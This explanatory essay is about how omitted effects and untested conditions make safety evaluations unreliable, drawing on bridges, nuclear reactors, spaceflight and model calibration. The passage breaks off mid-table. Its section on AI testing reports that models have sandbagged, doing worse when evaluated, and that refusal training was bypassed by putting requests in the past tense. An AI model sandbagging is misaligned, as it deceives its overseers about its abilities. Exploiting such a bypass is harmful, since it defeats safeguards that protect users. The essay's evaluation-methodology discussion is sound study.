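# Untested conditions and omitted effects in safety evaluation

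## What a safety evaluation tests and what it leaves out

A safety evaluation is a test, calculation or simulation that people use to decide whether a system is safe enough for some purpose. Engineers evaluate bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors this way. In recent years, AI companies and government institutes have also begun to evaluate AI models before release, checking for abilities such as breaking into computer networks or explaining how to make a biological weapon. The evaluation substitutes for the real situation. Engineers simulate a reactor accident because they can't stage one, and evaluators give a chatbot a few hundred test tasks in place of the millions of conversations it will have after release.

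Safety evaluations often have to test a stand-in because the real event can't be tested. In *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003) include the failure of a full-size reactor containment building and a transport accident involving a nuclear weapon among the events that engineers can never physically test. But any stand-in is simpler than the real thing and may lack something that influences the real outcome, which is called an *omitted effect*. The real system may also run in an *untested regime*, a range of conditions in which nobody has checked the model against reality or tested the system. Many omissions are harmless. The example of a bridge will introduce the terms needed to identify the harmful ones and to say whether they make a system look safer or less safe than it is.

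### A bridge tested under cars and used by lorries

An engineer wants to show that the middle of a small road bridge, with a concrete deck lying on steel girders, sags by less than 30 mm when two 30-tonne lorries stand on it. (The numbers are invented.) This claim is the *safety conclusion*, the statement that a harmful quantity stays below a stated *limit*, here 30 mm. The engineer's model predicts 0.4 mm of sag per tonne, so 24 mm for the two lorries. The *margin* is the difference between the predicted value and the limit, here 6 mm.

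The engineer has no lorries available, so ten cars with a total weight of 15 tonnes are parked on the bridge. The model predicts a deflection of 6 mm, and the instruments measure 5.8 mm.

*Validation* means comparing a model's predictions with what happens in the real world. Oberkampf and his co-authors use the word for the measured size of the disagreement and leave open whether the agreement is good enough. Engineers can therefore validate a model carefully and find that it is off by 40 per cent. Twenty years later, in *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), an interview for NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, Oberkampf said of validation: "It is not a statement of good, bad, or adequate."

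The *validation domain* is the set of conditions in which someone has made the comparison. For the bridge, it covers loads of up to 15 tonnes from parked cars. The *application domain* is the set of conditions in which the safety conclusion has to hold, and for the bridge it includes a 60-tonne load from lorry traffic. Oberkampf and colleagues write that in most engineering design the validation domain completely covers the application domain. Occasionally the two overlap only in part, as for the crash behaviour of a new car body or a probe entering the atmosphere of another planet. For many systems whose failure would be catastrophic, they believe the domains don't overlap at all, because nobody can run an experiment under conditions close enough to the ones that matter.

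A model's accuracy varies even within its validation domain. *Methodology for Diagnostic Load Testing* (Lantsoght, Bonifaz and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of the new Los Pájaros Bridge in Quito, Ecuador, in which engineers used eight trucks weighing about 240 tonnes in total, some 55 per cent of the design load. The design model predicted a largest downward movement of 43 mm for one girder, and the engineers measured 37 mm, so the prediction was on the safe side. For the same girder's largest upward movement, the model predicted 16 mm and the engineers measured 17 mm, which put the prediction slightly on the unsafe side.

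The domain also has many dimensions, such as weight, position, speed, temperature and the age of the concrete. Suppose engineers test heavy loads in summer and light loads in winter. A heavy load in winter falls within the tested ranges of both weight and temperature, but the engineers never tested that combination or anything close to it.

The small bridge has no bolts joining its deck to its girders. Under cars, the two still stick together and bend as one stiff beam, which is why the model fits so well. Lantsoght and colleagues warn that a bridge may lose this unintended bond at larger loads, and they advise against relying on it. If the bond gives way at 40 tonnes and the sag rises to 0.6 mm per tonne, the two lorries produce a sag of 36 mm instead of the 24 mm the engineer promised. The engineer has then given *false reassurance*, the conclusion that something is safe when it is not.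 The 12 mm error is twice the margin. If it had been smaller than the margin, the verdict would still have been right.

An omission can also make the predicted sag too large. For a second bridge, the model predicts a sag of 32 mm, above the same 30 mm limit, so the engineer keeps lorries off. But the model leaves out the kerbs and railings, which stiffen the structure, and the true sag would be 28 mm. This is a *false alarm*, the conclusion that something is unsafe when it is safe. Hauliers have to take a detour, but nobody is hurt, so engineers usually prefer this error. A town whose only bridge is closed might disagree.

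Real load tests stop short of the extreme load on purpose, since a test must not damage the bridge. Under the Spanish guidelines that the Quito engineers followed, the test load should produce about 60 per cent of the effect the bridge must be able to bear in the extreme case, and never more than 70 per cent. If the bridge responds in proportion to the load up to that point, engineers assume that it will continue to do so. Lantsoght and colleagues add that such a test gives no information about the strength of the section being assessed. The test shows how the bridge bends under the weight of the trucks, but engineers calculate its strength from the equations in the design code.

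### Four kinds of omission

Reports on evaluations often have a paragraph headed "limitations", and it tends to mix four situations in which the evaluator knows very different things.

Evaluators leave out some effects knowingly. An engineer who omits the bridge's kerbs and railings, for example, knows that they exist and can estimate roughly how much they stiffen it. Oberkampf and colleagues class deliberate simplifications as "acknowledged" errors and point out that one can in principle measure them, because their origin is known. These omissions are the easiest to handle, provided that somebody has made the estimate, since merely mentioning that the wind was neglected doesn't show how much it matters.

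A safety evaluation also leaves out effects that nobody thought of. In some concrete, for example, a slow chemical process called the alkali-silica reaction reduces resistance to shearing. If no one on the team has heard of it, they will leave it out of both the model and the list of things the model ignores, so no one can estimate the size of its effect. Evaluators can run tests that might reveal such effects. Oberkampf and colleagues describe how an experiment on several interacting processes at once can reveal an important phenomenon that was wholly unexpected.

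An effect is more deceptive when the model includes it but nobody has checked it against reality. Suppose the engineer wants to let lorries drive across the bridge instead of standing on it. Moving lorries bounce, so the engineer multiplies the sag by 1.2, a figure from a handbook, and gets 28.8 mm, which is still under the limit. A factor of 1.3 would give 31.2 mm, which is over it. The test can't show which factor is right, because every car in it stood still. Yet anyone who reads the calculation sees a line for bouncing and assumes that someone has dealt with it. Driving the test vehicles across at several speeds would show which factor to use. The same problem often arises when processes are combined, because a team may validate two processes separately but never together. Oberkampf and colleagues give the safety assessment of failing reactors and of nuclear waste repositories as examples.

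Finally, evaluators may check an effect properly and then rely on it outside the range they checked. The engineer's model included the bond between deck and girders, and the test with the cars confirmed it at 15 tonnes, but the engineer relied on it at 60. Similarly, the analysts of the foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 used a model far outside the range of impacts it fitted. Good agreement inside the range makes this error more tempting. NAFEMS treats any calculation beyond the validation domain as an extrapolation, which needs either a wider allowance for error or new experiments. According to NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain*, engineers do not yet have a single measure of how far is too far to extrapolate.

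### The same structure in a test of an AI model

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would really help criminals who break into computers. It gives version 2.0 of the model 50 hacking exercises. The model gets a command line but no internet access, one attempt at each exercise, and $20 of computing per attempt. It solves 4. The company had decided beforehand that 10 would be too many, so it announces that the model poses little risk of this sort.

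The company tested a particular version of the model, with particular tools, on a fixed budget, at chosen tasks. From this it drew a conclusion about the model's risk in use. The company's limit is 10 exercises, and its margin is 6. The application domain covers everything users will do with the model after release. They may connect it to the internet, let it try a hundred times, or get a version 2.1 that the company has trained further.

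The same four kinds of omission occur in safety evaluations. The company deliberately turned off internet access for safety, and could estimate the effect by running some exercises with and without it. If a simple program stands in for a network's defenders, the test includes defence, but perhaps no one has compared the program with real defenders. Applying the result to version 2.1 extends it beyond the range that was checked. There may also be a way to get more out of the model that no one has thought of yet.

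In one respect the AI case is harder than the bridge, because the company counts solved exercises but draws a conclusion about crime, whereas the bridge engineer's measurement and conclusion are both in millimetres. Nobody knows how many break-ins a margin of six exercises would prevent, so the company must argue separately that the score would stay low under the conditions of real use and that a model with a low score gives criminals little help. Repeating the test with more tools and money supports only the first argument.

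### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing the field has to an official survey of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In the latest edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. They attribute the gap to three limitations of current testing.

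Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) fail to measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut. A developer may also have trained the model on the test questions, and most developers do not track or disclose whether this has happened. Both faults raise scores, which can make a model seem more dangerous than it is on a test of weapons knowledge, or safer than it is on a test of good conduct. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, models have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. On a test of dangerous abilities, this makes a model seem safer than it is. Testing some of these abilities properly would require the model to do something dangerous, such as part of the work of developing a weapon.

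Even a benchmark that measures its subject well may not predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models further trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. This inference is a little strong, because researchers who can measure such errors can also test for them before release. Their medical example comes closer to validation in the engineering sense. Across more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave some answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous. Real work can also expose less alarming weaknesses. In another study, an AI agent wrote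 working code, but people had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

The remaining limitation is that testers cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers found that they could get round this training by putting the request in the past tense. This rephrasing takes no effort or skill, and a test suite written entirely in the present tense would not have detected the weakness.

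Bengio and colleagues caution that the risk may still be high when a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) reports no serious problem, especially if the team had little access or few resources. The team's members, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and whether the model has tools can all change the outcome considerably. The choice of examples and the wording of the prompt similarly affect capability tests, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a model *cannot* do something. In 2025, for example, several developers could not rule out through testing that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.

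## When an omission changes the safety conclusion

An omission changes a safety conclusion when it makes the real outcome worse than the predicted one by more than the margin. Write *M* for the prediction, *T* for the limit and *R* for what really happens. If the evaluator left out *n* effects, then

*R* = *M* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ

where each *e* is the amount by which one omitted effect raises or lowers the result. A positive *e* makes reality worse than the prediction, and a negative one makes it better. The safety conclusion is that *R* is below *T*. Subtracting *M* from both sides turns it into

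*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ < *T* − *M*

The right-hand side is the margin, so the conclusion is true exactly when the omitted effects add up to less than the margin. For the bridge whose deck comes loose from its girders, the omitted effects added up to 12 mm and the margin was 6 mm, so the conclusion was false. The inequality also covers false alarms, such as the bridge with the stiff kerbs, which was safe because −4 mm < 30 mm − 32 mm.

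Both sides of the inequality change with the conditions, so it has to hold everywhere in the application domain. Under 15 tonnes of parked cars, the bond held and the margin was 24 mm. An omitted effect that averages to zero over a year can still make the conclusion false on a single afternoon when two full lorries meet in the middle.

Evaluators seldom know the value of each *e*, or they would have put it in the model. They can still justify leaving it out if they know it can't exceed a certain size. Suppose the engineer neglects uneven heating of the deck, which can add at most 2 mm, and worn bearings, which can add at most 1.5 mm. Together they add at most 3.5 mm, which is less than a margin of 6 mm. The hard part of such a bounding argument is showing that the bounds hold under all relevant conditions.

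Evaluators can also leave out an effect if it can only reduce the danger. Kerbs stiffen a bridge, for example, so evaluators can't miss a sag by ignoring them, and they don't need to estimate how much stiffness the kerbs add. Even if a lorry knocks the kerbs off, *e* only returns to zero. Many evaluations combine the two grounds, counting the helpful effects as zero and adding up the bounds on the rest.

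The size of an error in an estimate doesn't by itself determine whether the safety conclusion is wrong. Suppose the conclusion is that a bridge will sag less than 30 mm. If the model predicts 5 mm and the bridge sags 20 mm, the model is wrong by a factor of four but the conclusion is still true. If it predicts 29 mm and the bridge sags 30.5 mm, the model is off by only about 5 per cent but the conclusion is false. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on estimating the risk of very rare catastrophes, asks whether a model is adequate rather than whether it is correct. An adequate model predicts the relevant features as precisely as the question requires. A climate model that gives only global temperature and rainfall may be adequate for some purposes, but not for judging how future generations will fare, because that depends on local weather.

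### The direction depends on the claim

Whether an omitted effect makes a safety conclusion too reassuring or too cautious depends on what the evaluation is supposed to show. Take the company whose model solved 4 of 50 hacking exercises, against a limit of 10. If people with better tools could get the same model to solve 12, the test would have understated its skill by 8 exercises, more than the margin of 6, and the company would have given false reassurance about misuse.

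Now suppose a hospital wants to use the model to find weaknesses in its own network before criminals do. It has decided to rely on the model only if it solves at least 10 exercises, so a high score is the good outcome here, unlike in the company's case. The hospital sees a score of 4 and keeps its human staff on the job. This decision is also mistaken, but it is cautious, because the hospital forgoes some help and doesn't rely on an inadequate model to protect patients' records. If the test had overstated the model's skill, perhaps because the answers were in its training data, the company would have made the cautious mistake and the hospital the dangerous one.

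The company might also claim that releasing the model won't increase the number of successful break-ins. That depends on how much attackers gain compared with defenders. A test that understates the model's skill understates both gains, so nobody can tell whether it makes release look safer or riskier than it is without estimating who benefits more.

Readers learn little from a description of a test as "conservative" unless they know which claim the test is conservative about. The model of the Quito bridge, for example, was conservative about one of a girder's movements but not the other.

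### Nine small effects

Suppose an evaluator omits nine effects, each of which changes the result by 2 units, and the safety margin is 10 units. A reviewer who checks each effect separately will accept all nine omissions, because none exceeds the margin alone. But if the effects all add in the same direction, together they change the result by 18 units, which exceeds the margin.

If each effect is equally likely to raise or lower the result, and the signs are independent, the expected sum of the nine is zero. Each effect has a variance of 2² = 4, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has a variance of 36 and a standard deviation of √36 = 6. A typical sum therefore fits inside the margin, but the sum reaches 10 whenever at least seven of the nine effects are positive. This happens in 46 of the 512 possible patterns of signs, or about 9 per cent.

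If all nine effects are positive, they total 18 and exceed the margin by 8. The safety conclusion can also be false when some effects are negative. If each effect independently has a three-in-four chance of being positive, the conclusion is false about 60 per cent of the time.

Both ways of adding are in regular use. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed how the weapons laboratories judge nuclear warheads that they no longer test. Its report, *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), describes the customary method for independent uncertainties, which is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. "More conservatively", one may simply add the sizes. For the nine effects, the first method gives 6 and the second gives 18, so with a margin of 10 the safety conclusion depends on which one is used.

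As omitted effects become smaller and more numerous, their total depends more on whether they share a sign or have independent signs. Ninety effects of size 0.2 add up to 18 if they share a sign, but if their signs are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of only 1.9. An evaluator who divides the omitted effects into ninety tiny items may find the list reassuring, but that is justified only if the signs are independent.

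### Why omissions may share a sign

An evaluator might hope that overlooked effects behave like coin tosses, as many helpful as harmful. The argument against this hope runs as follows.

1. People leave conditions out of a test for reasons. Often the test would be dangerous, or it would cost too much, or nobody has yet met the conditions.
2. Conditions with these features tend to make the outcome worse.
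3. Evaluators have no equally strong reason to leave out effects that make the outcome better.
4. So omitted effects are positive more often than negative, and they add up where independent ones would cancel.

Spaceflight offers some support for the opening premise. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett based on work for NASA, attributes missed risks partly to the cost of testing. Tests of the complete vehicle in flight conditions could reveal these risks, but nobody can afford enough tests to show that an accident is very unlikely.

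There are three reasons to expect such conditions to be worse. A test is considered dangerous because somebody thinks the result could be bad. An expensive test usually involves running the complete system for a long time, so a fault in one part can spread to another. And when a condition is new, nobody has had a chance to fix what goes wrong in it. Benjamin and colleagues show this last mechanism at work in rockets. Among the first five flights of launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1999, 21 of 75 failed (28 per cent), while the long-run failure rate was about 7 per cent. In the early years of the four systems they examined, the probability of losing a vehicle halved about every 40 flights, because engineers removed each cause of failure once it had appeared. The American Delta rocket also supports this explanation. Its builders started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced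 the parts that had proved unreliable, and Delta began service with almost no hidden risk of this kind.

Ord and colleagues give a separate reason why omissions would tend to shift a risk estimate in the same direction, and it doesn't depend on which tests were chosen. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Allowing for a flaw in the report can hardly lower that figure, but it can raise it a great deal. If the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the probability comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They answer the objection that an error could go either way by saying that this is true of ordinary estimates but not of extremely low ones. An estimate of a 40 per cent chance of an accident, for example, could be much too high or much too low.

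Measurements of the effect exist, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear. Analysts used a risk model built after the loss of Columbia to estimate in hindsight how dangerous each earlier Shuttle launch had been. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time, before the Challenger and Columbia accidents had revealed their causes. The actual risk was about five times that figure just before the 25th flight, which ended in the Challenger accident, and about three times just before the 87th. But this method adds overlooked dangers to known ones and never subtracts for overlooked safeguards, so the ratio could not have been below one.

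Benjamin and colleagues' comparison for nuclear reactors is a fairer test, because the result could have either supported or contradicted the prediction. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is about four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4 per cent. Benjamin and colleagues trace two of the accidents to causes that the study left out. The control room at Three Mile Island had poor instruments, and operators at Chernobyl took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. However, three accidents are a small sample, and the study's prediction was for American reactors, not Soviet or Japanese ones.

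The premise about helpful effects is the weakest. Analysts do leave out things that reduce danger, and the standard example is operators who notice a fault and correct it. In a letter about a 1993 reactor incident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledged that its basic accident models lacked some of the backup equipment and recovery actions that plants had recently added. It warned that its estimates of core damage "could be conservative for certain accident sequences". According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the study's results were most likely too high overall, by a factor of 12, and if they were too low, it was by a factor of less than 4. That appraisal covered the study's numerical results in general, while Benjamin and colleagues counted only core melts, so the two don't directly contradict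 each other, but they give very different impressions of the study.

Operators can also prevent accidents or contribute to them. A model without people omits both the engineer who restarts a pump and the crew at Chernobyl. So the argument that omissions all bias the conclusion in the same direction fails as a general law. It is strongest for conditions that evaluators skipped because testing them was dangerous, too expensive or impossible. If they left out a safeguard because they couldn't prove it would work, the evaluation more likely overstates the risk. The reason for an omission is therefore some evidence of the direction of the error, and recording it helps readers judge that direction.

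### Effects that act together

Separately measured effects add up to the right total only if the size of each doesn't depend on the others. Eardley and colleagues use a petrol engine to show how this can fail. The fuel in a cylinder ignites only if the spark has enough energy, and any energy beyond that barely changes the engine's power. They call the sudden drop in power below this threshold a "cliff".

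In an example with invented numbers, the engine's spark normally has 30 units of energy, and ignition needs 20. Cold weather takes away 6 units, and so does a worn plug. A tester runs the engine in the cold with a new plug, then in warm weather with a worn plug. Each time the spark has 24 units and the engine delivers full power, so the tester records that neither cold nor wear reduces power. On a cold morning with a worn plug, the spark has 18 units and the engine produces no power.

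In the notation above, the sum needs another term for the interaction between the two effects, which the tester could not have detected in either run. The number of such terms grows quickly with the number of effects. Nine omitted effects form 36 pairs, and if each pair adds half a unit, the pairs add 18 units in total, which exceeds a margin of 10 even if each of the nine had no effect on its own.

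In the engine example, a tester can remedy this by applying the margin condition to the energy of the spark instead of the power of the engine. The spark has a margin of 10 units and the two effects take away 12, so simple addition now predicts the failure. This works when the tester knows that the threshold exists. Eardley and colleagues urged the weapons laboratories to set up a formal process for finding every cliff and its causes, because the usual formulas for combining errors fail near a cliff.

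In both Shuttle accidents, damage crossed from one part of the vehicle to another. Hot gas leaked past a seal in one of Challenger's boosters and struck the neighbouring fuel tank, and insulating foam from Columbia's tank punctured the wing. Benjamin and colleagues point out that tests of separate subsystems tend to miss such sequences, because the damage follows a path that no designer intended.

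### Putting the effect back

Philosophers of science call false assumptions in a model idealizations, and have long asked when they are harmless. The abstract of Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealization as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories, so the term covers effects an evaluator leaves out on purpose but not those nobody thought of. The usual test, which goes back to McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985), is to put the missing effect back, or replace the false assumption with a truer one, and check whether the result still holds. Rice's *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (2018) describes how philosophers use this test to show that an idealization is irrelevant because removing it barely changes the model's predictions. A safety evaluator can accept a larger change as long as the prediction stays below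 the limit.

A steel cylinder of nitrogen at 27 °C shows how the test works. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract one another. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use the van der Waals equation, which drops both assumptions, as their standard case of a more realistic model. Solved for the pressure *P*, it reads

*P* = *ρkθ* / (1 − *bρ*) − *aρ*²

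where *ρ* is the density of the gas, *θ* its temperature, *k* the gas constant, and *a* and *b* are constants for the particular gas. If *a* and *b* are both zero, the ideal gas law returns. With the usual constants for nitrogen, the two omitted effects have the following sizes.

| Pressure in bar, rounded | 4 moles per litre | 10 moles per litre |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law | 100 | 249 |
| Added because molecules take up room | +18 | +157 |
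| Removed because molecules attract one another | −22 | −137 |
| Van der Waals equation | 96 | 270 |

The ideal gas law errs slightly on the safe side at the lower density, but it underestimates the pressure at the higher density. If the cylinder's limit is 260 bar, the calculated pressure at the higher density leaves a margin of 11 bar. The omitted effects add about 20 bar, so the actual pressure would exceed the limit. With a limit of 300 bar, the cylinder would still be safe despite the same error. Including only one of the omitted effects would make the estimate worse. An engineer who added only the attraction would calculate 112 bar for the dense gas and wrongly conclude that a 260-bar cylinder was safe to fill.

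Several philosophers doubt that scientists can generally carry out this test. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, question whether later work simply corrects a model's simplifications. As Luo and Chua explain the complaint, scientists rarely begin with the full situation and strip it down, so they have no earlier version to go back to. Luo and Chua also read Weisberg as saying that the test requires returning to a complete representation of the world, which nobody has. Rice adds that some assumptions are so entangled that scientists can't remove them individually.

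Luo and Chua answer that the test requires only a somewhat more realistic model, not a complete representation, as long as that model comes close to the simple one in the respects that matter for the purpose. The van der Waals equation is false, since it treats molecules as hard, featureless balls, but physicists can still use it to find where the ideal gas law can be trusted. When assumptions are entangled, Luo and Chua suggest comparing the model with one built in a different way. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists suspected that this assumption alone produced the singularities inside them, where the theory breaks down. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later derived singularities without it. Luo and Chua let the context determine what counts as close enough, which can sound evasive in physics. Safety evaluators have less freedom because the margin determines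 how close the models must be.

### The objection that every model omits nearly everything

One objection is that pointing to an omission is no criticism of a safety evaluation, because every model omits something. A model of a bridge, for example, omits the colour of the lorries and the pull of the Moon. On this view, if any omission could overturn a safety conclusion, no evaluation could ever support one.

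But the margin condition doesn't require a complete list of omitted effects. It limits their sum, which a test on the real object measures. When the ten cars stood on the bridge, the Moon and everything else absent from the model also acted on it, and together they moved the deck 0.2 mm from its predicted position. (The individual effects may have been larger, if they cancelled or if the engineer had adjusted the model's stiffness to fit earlier measurements.) The engineer has no such measurement outside the tested conditions, so the objection is stronger there.

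Ord and colleagues answer a version of this objection. Nobody can completely exclude the possibility that dropping a pencil leads to disaster, so their reasoning might seem to rule out every action. They reply that with no plausible mechanism linking the pencil to a disaster, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities balance. The same reply applies to breakfast and the colour of the lorries, but not to the bond between deck and girders, because engineers know how a heavy load could break it.

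The 1954 thermonuclear test Castle Bravo shows how omitting one mechanism can change a safety conclusion. The designers' model left out many details that didn't matter, but it also left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which according to Ord and colleagues supplied most of the energy. The designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew.

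## Models that fit their tests and fail outside them

A model that lacks an important effect can still fit its tests perfectly, because engineers often choose a model's constants so that its predictions match the test measurements. If the missing effect rose and fell together with something in the model during the tests, the fitted constants include its influence. The model can then fail in conditions where the two no longer vary together.

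### How a fitted model hides an omission

An electrical transformer heats up under load. Suppose its temperature rise in degrees, *y*, depends on the load in megawatts, *x*, and on how many hours the load has lasted, *z*:

*y* = 2*x* + 3*z*

(The numbers are invented, and a real transformer doesn't warm in straight lines.) The engineers don't know this equation. They think that only the load matters, so they use the model *y* = *βx* and choose *β* from tests. Their test schedule holds heavy loads for longer than light ones, at half an hour per megawatt, so *z* = 0.5*x* in every run. The temperature rise they measure is therefore

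*y* = 2*x* + 3(0.5*x*) = 3.5*x*

The engineers set *β* to 3.5, and the model fits every measurement exactly. In service, however, loads last two hours per megawatt, so a load of 10 megawatts lasts 20 hours. It heats the transformer by 80 degrees, while the model predicts 35. The limit is 60 degrees, so the engineers believed they had a margin of 25 degrees, but the transformer exceeds the limit by 20.

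Statisticians call this fault in a fitted constant *omitted-variable bias*. Let the truth be *y* = *ax* + *bz*, and let the engineers fit *y* = *βx* by least squares, which means choosing the *β* that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The result is

*β* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*² = *a* + *b*(Σ*xz* / Σ*x*²)

Write *c* for the last fraction, which measures how strongly *z* rose with *x* during the tests. The bias is *bc*. It disappears if the omitted variable has no influence (*b* = 0) or if it didn't go along with *x* in the tests (*c* = 0). For the transformer it is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The error in a later prediction is

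(*ax* + *bz*) − (*a* + *bc*)*x* = *b*(*z* − *cx*)

so it depends on how far *z* departs from the relation it had to *x* in the tests. With 10 megawatts for 20 hours, the error is 3(20 − 5) = 45 degrees. With 10 megawatts for a few minutes, it is about −15 degrees, and the model overstates the danger. The engineers saw no error of either kind, because *z* equalled *cx* in every run.

More tests on the same schedule wouldn't help the engineers. A common safeguard is to hold back some of the measurements, fit the model to the rest and check its predictions against those held back. But those runs followed the schedule too, so the model would pass. In practice the hours would vary a little, and if they strayed from the schedule by about 12 minutes, the temperatures would scatter by about 0.6 degrees. The engineers would probably blame their thermometers and promise predictions accurate to within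 about a degree.

Adding the duration to the model isn't enough either. If the engineers fit *y* = *ax* + *bz* to the same runs, every pair (*a*, *b*) with *a* + 0.5*b* = 3.5 fits perfectly. The true pair, (2, 3), predicts 80 degrees for the long load, while (3.5, 0) predicts 35 and (0.5, 6) predicts 125. A single run that breaks the schedule would identify the true pair. Ten megawatts for one hour, for example, produces a rise of 23 degrees, and only (2, 3) fits both that result and the earlier runs. Such a run takes little effort, but no one will think to do it without first suspecting that duration matters.

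### Model discrepancy

A model can also have the wrong shape, so that it differs from reality even with the best possible parameter values. This difference is the *model discrepancy*. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan gave it a term of its own in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), and their method became the standard starting point. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, set out its basic form, which without a scaling factor reads

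measurement = *f*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *ε*

Here *f* is the model, *x* the conditions, *θ* the parameter to be estimated, *δ* the discrepancy, which changes with the conditions, and *ε* the random measurement error.

The reason for including *δ* is easiest to see in a toy example, the "simple machine" of Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*. The machine turns effort, *x*, into work, *y*. In truth

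*y* = 0.65*x* / (1 + 0.05*x*)

but the model is a straight line, *y* = *θx*. The true value of *θ* is 0.65, the work obtained per unit of effort when the effort is small. The denominator stands for losses, such as friction, that grow with effort and that the model leaves out. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) uses the same machine with 31 observations, at efforts of up to 4.

A least-squares line through 31 evenly spaced points on this curve, from 0.2 to 4, has a slope of about 0.565, which is 13 per cent too low. If each measurement has a random error of about 0.05, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.557 to 0.572 for *θ*. If the engineers repeat all 31 measurements a hundred times, the interval shrinks to between 0.5640 and 0.5655, but the estimate is still about 13 per cent too low. The extra data makes them more certain of a wrong value because the formula allows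 only for random error, which averages out, and not for the error caused by fitting a straight line to a curve, which remains however many times they repeat the measurements. Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan warn that ignoring the discrepancy can make estimates biased and over-confident.

An engineer who plotted the averages of all those repeats would see the bend. The line runs only 0.05 below the curve in the middle of the range and 0.09 above it at the end, but at an effort of 10 it predicts 5.65 units of work and the machine delivers 4.33. Using the true parameter, 0.65, would raise the prediction to 6.5 and make it worse, because the wrong slope had partly made up for the missing losses. To predict outside the tests, the engineers therefore need to know something about the discrepancy as well as the parameter. *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014) cites Brynjarsdottir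 and O'Hagan for the same point, adding that the prior information about both must be accurate.

Kennedy and O'Hagan treated *δ* as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which neighbouring points tend to have similar values. According to the slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), they centred it on zero. With this term added, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's predictions for the simple machine were accurate within the range of the data, but the data couldn't show how much of the result came from *θx* and how much from *δ*(*x*). A slope of 0.565 with one discrepancy curve fits exactly as well as a slope of 0.65 with another, just as several pairs of values fitted the transformer. Beyond the data, a process centred on zero drifts back towards zero, with wide uncertainty, while the machine's real discrepancy keeps growing, from −0.43 at an effort of 4 to −2.17 at an effort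 of 10.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true parameter only when they gave the discrepancy a realistic prior, which means specifying in advance what sort of curve to expect. *Physical Parameter Calibration* shows how much the estimate depends on such assumptions. Assuming that the discrepancy averages zero over the whole range from 0.2 to 4 implies a *θ* of 0.574 for the exact curve. Someone who knows that friction hardly matters at low effort could assume a zero average only between 0.2 and 1, which implies 0.628. Using the true average discrepancy gives 0.65, but nobody knows that average without already knowing how the machine behaves.

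Li and Xiong develop this approach further and report accurate predictions for mirrors used in making computer chips, at temperatures far beyond those in the data they fitted. They say existing methods have largely failed to solve the problem of extrapolation. However, their proof that the parameter can be recovered requires the user to set the average discrepancy over chosen conditions in advance, and they suggest using zero if nothing is known about it. For the simple machine, that default gives the wrong answer, and the measurements can't reveal the error.

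### Carrying measured error to new conditions

Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, measure the model's error at each tested condition and extend the trend in those errors to the condition that matters. They then widen the prediction's uncertainty range by the extrapolated error.

Roy and Oberkampf use the example of a wind tunnel in which the air must not get colder than 80 kelvin (K), because colder air would start to condense and could damage the models being tested. The calculated temperature is 85.3 K at the intended pressure of 20 megapascals, a margin of 5.3 K. The experimental measurements, which they invented for the illustration, cover only 7, 10 and 12 megapascals. At each of these pressures, they compare the spread of measured temperatures with the spread of predicted ones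 and express the mismatch as a single figure in kelvin.

| Pressure in megapascals | Mismatch in kelvin |
|---|---|
| 7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.89 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 20, from a straight line through the others | 2.30 ± 0.97 |

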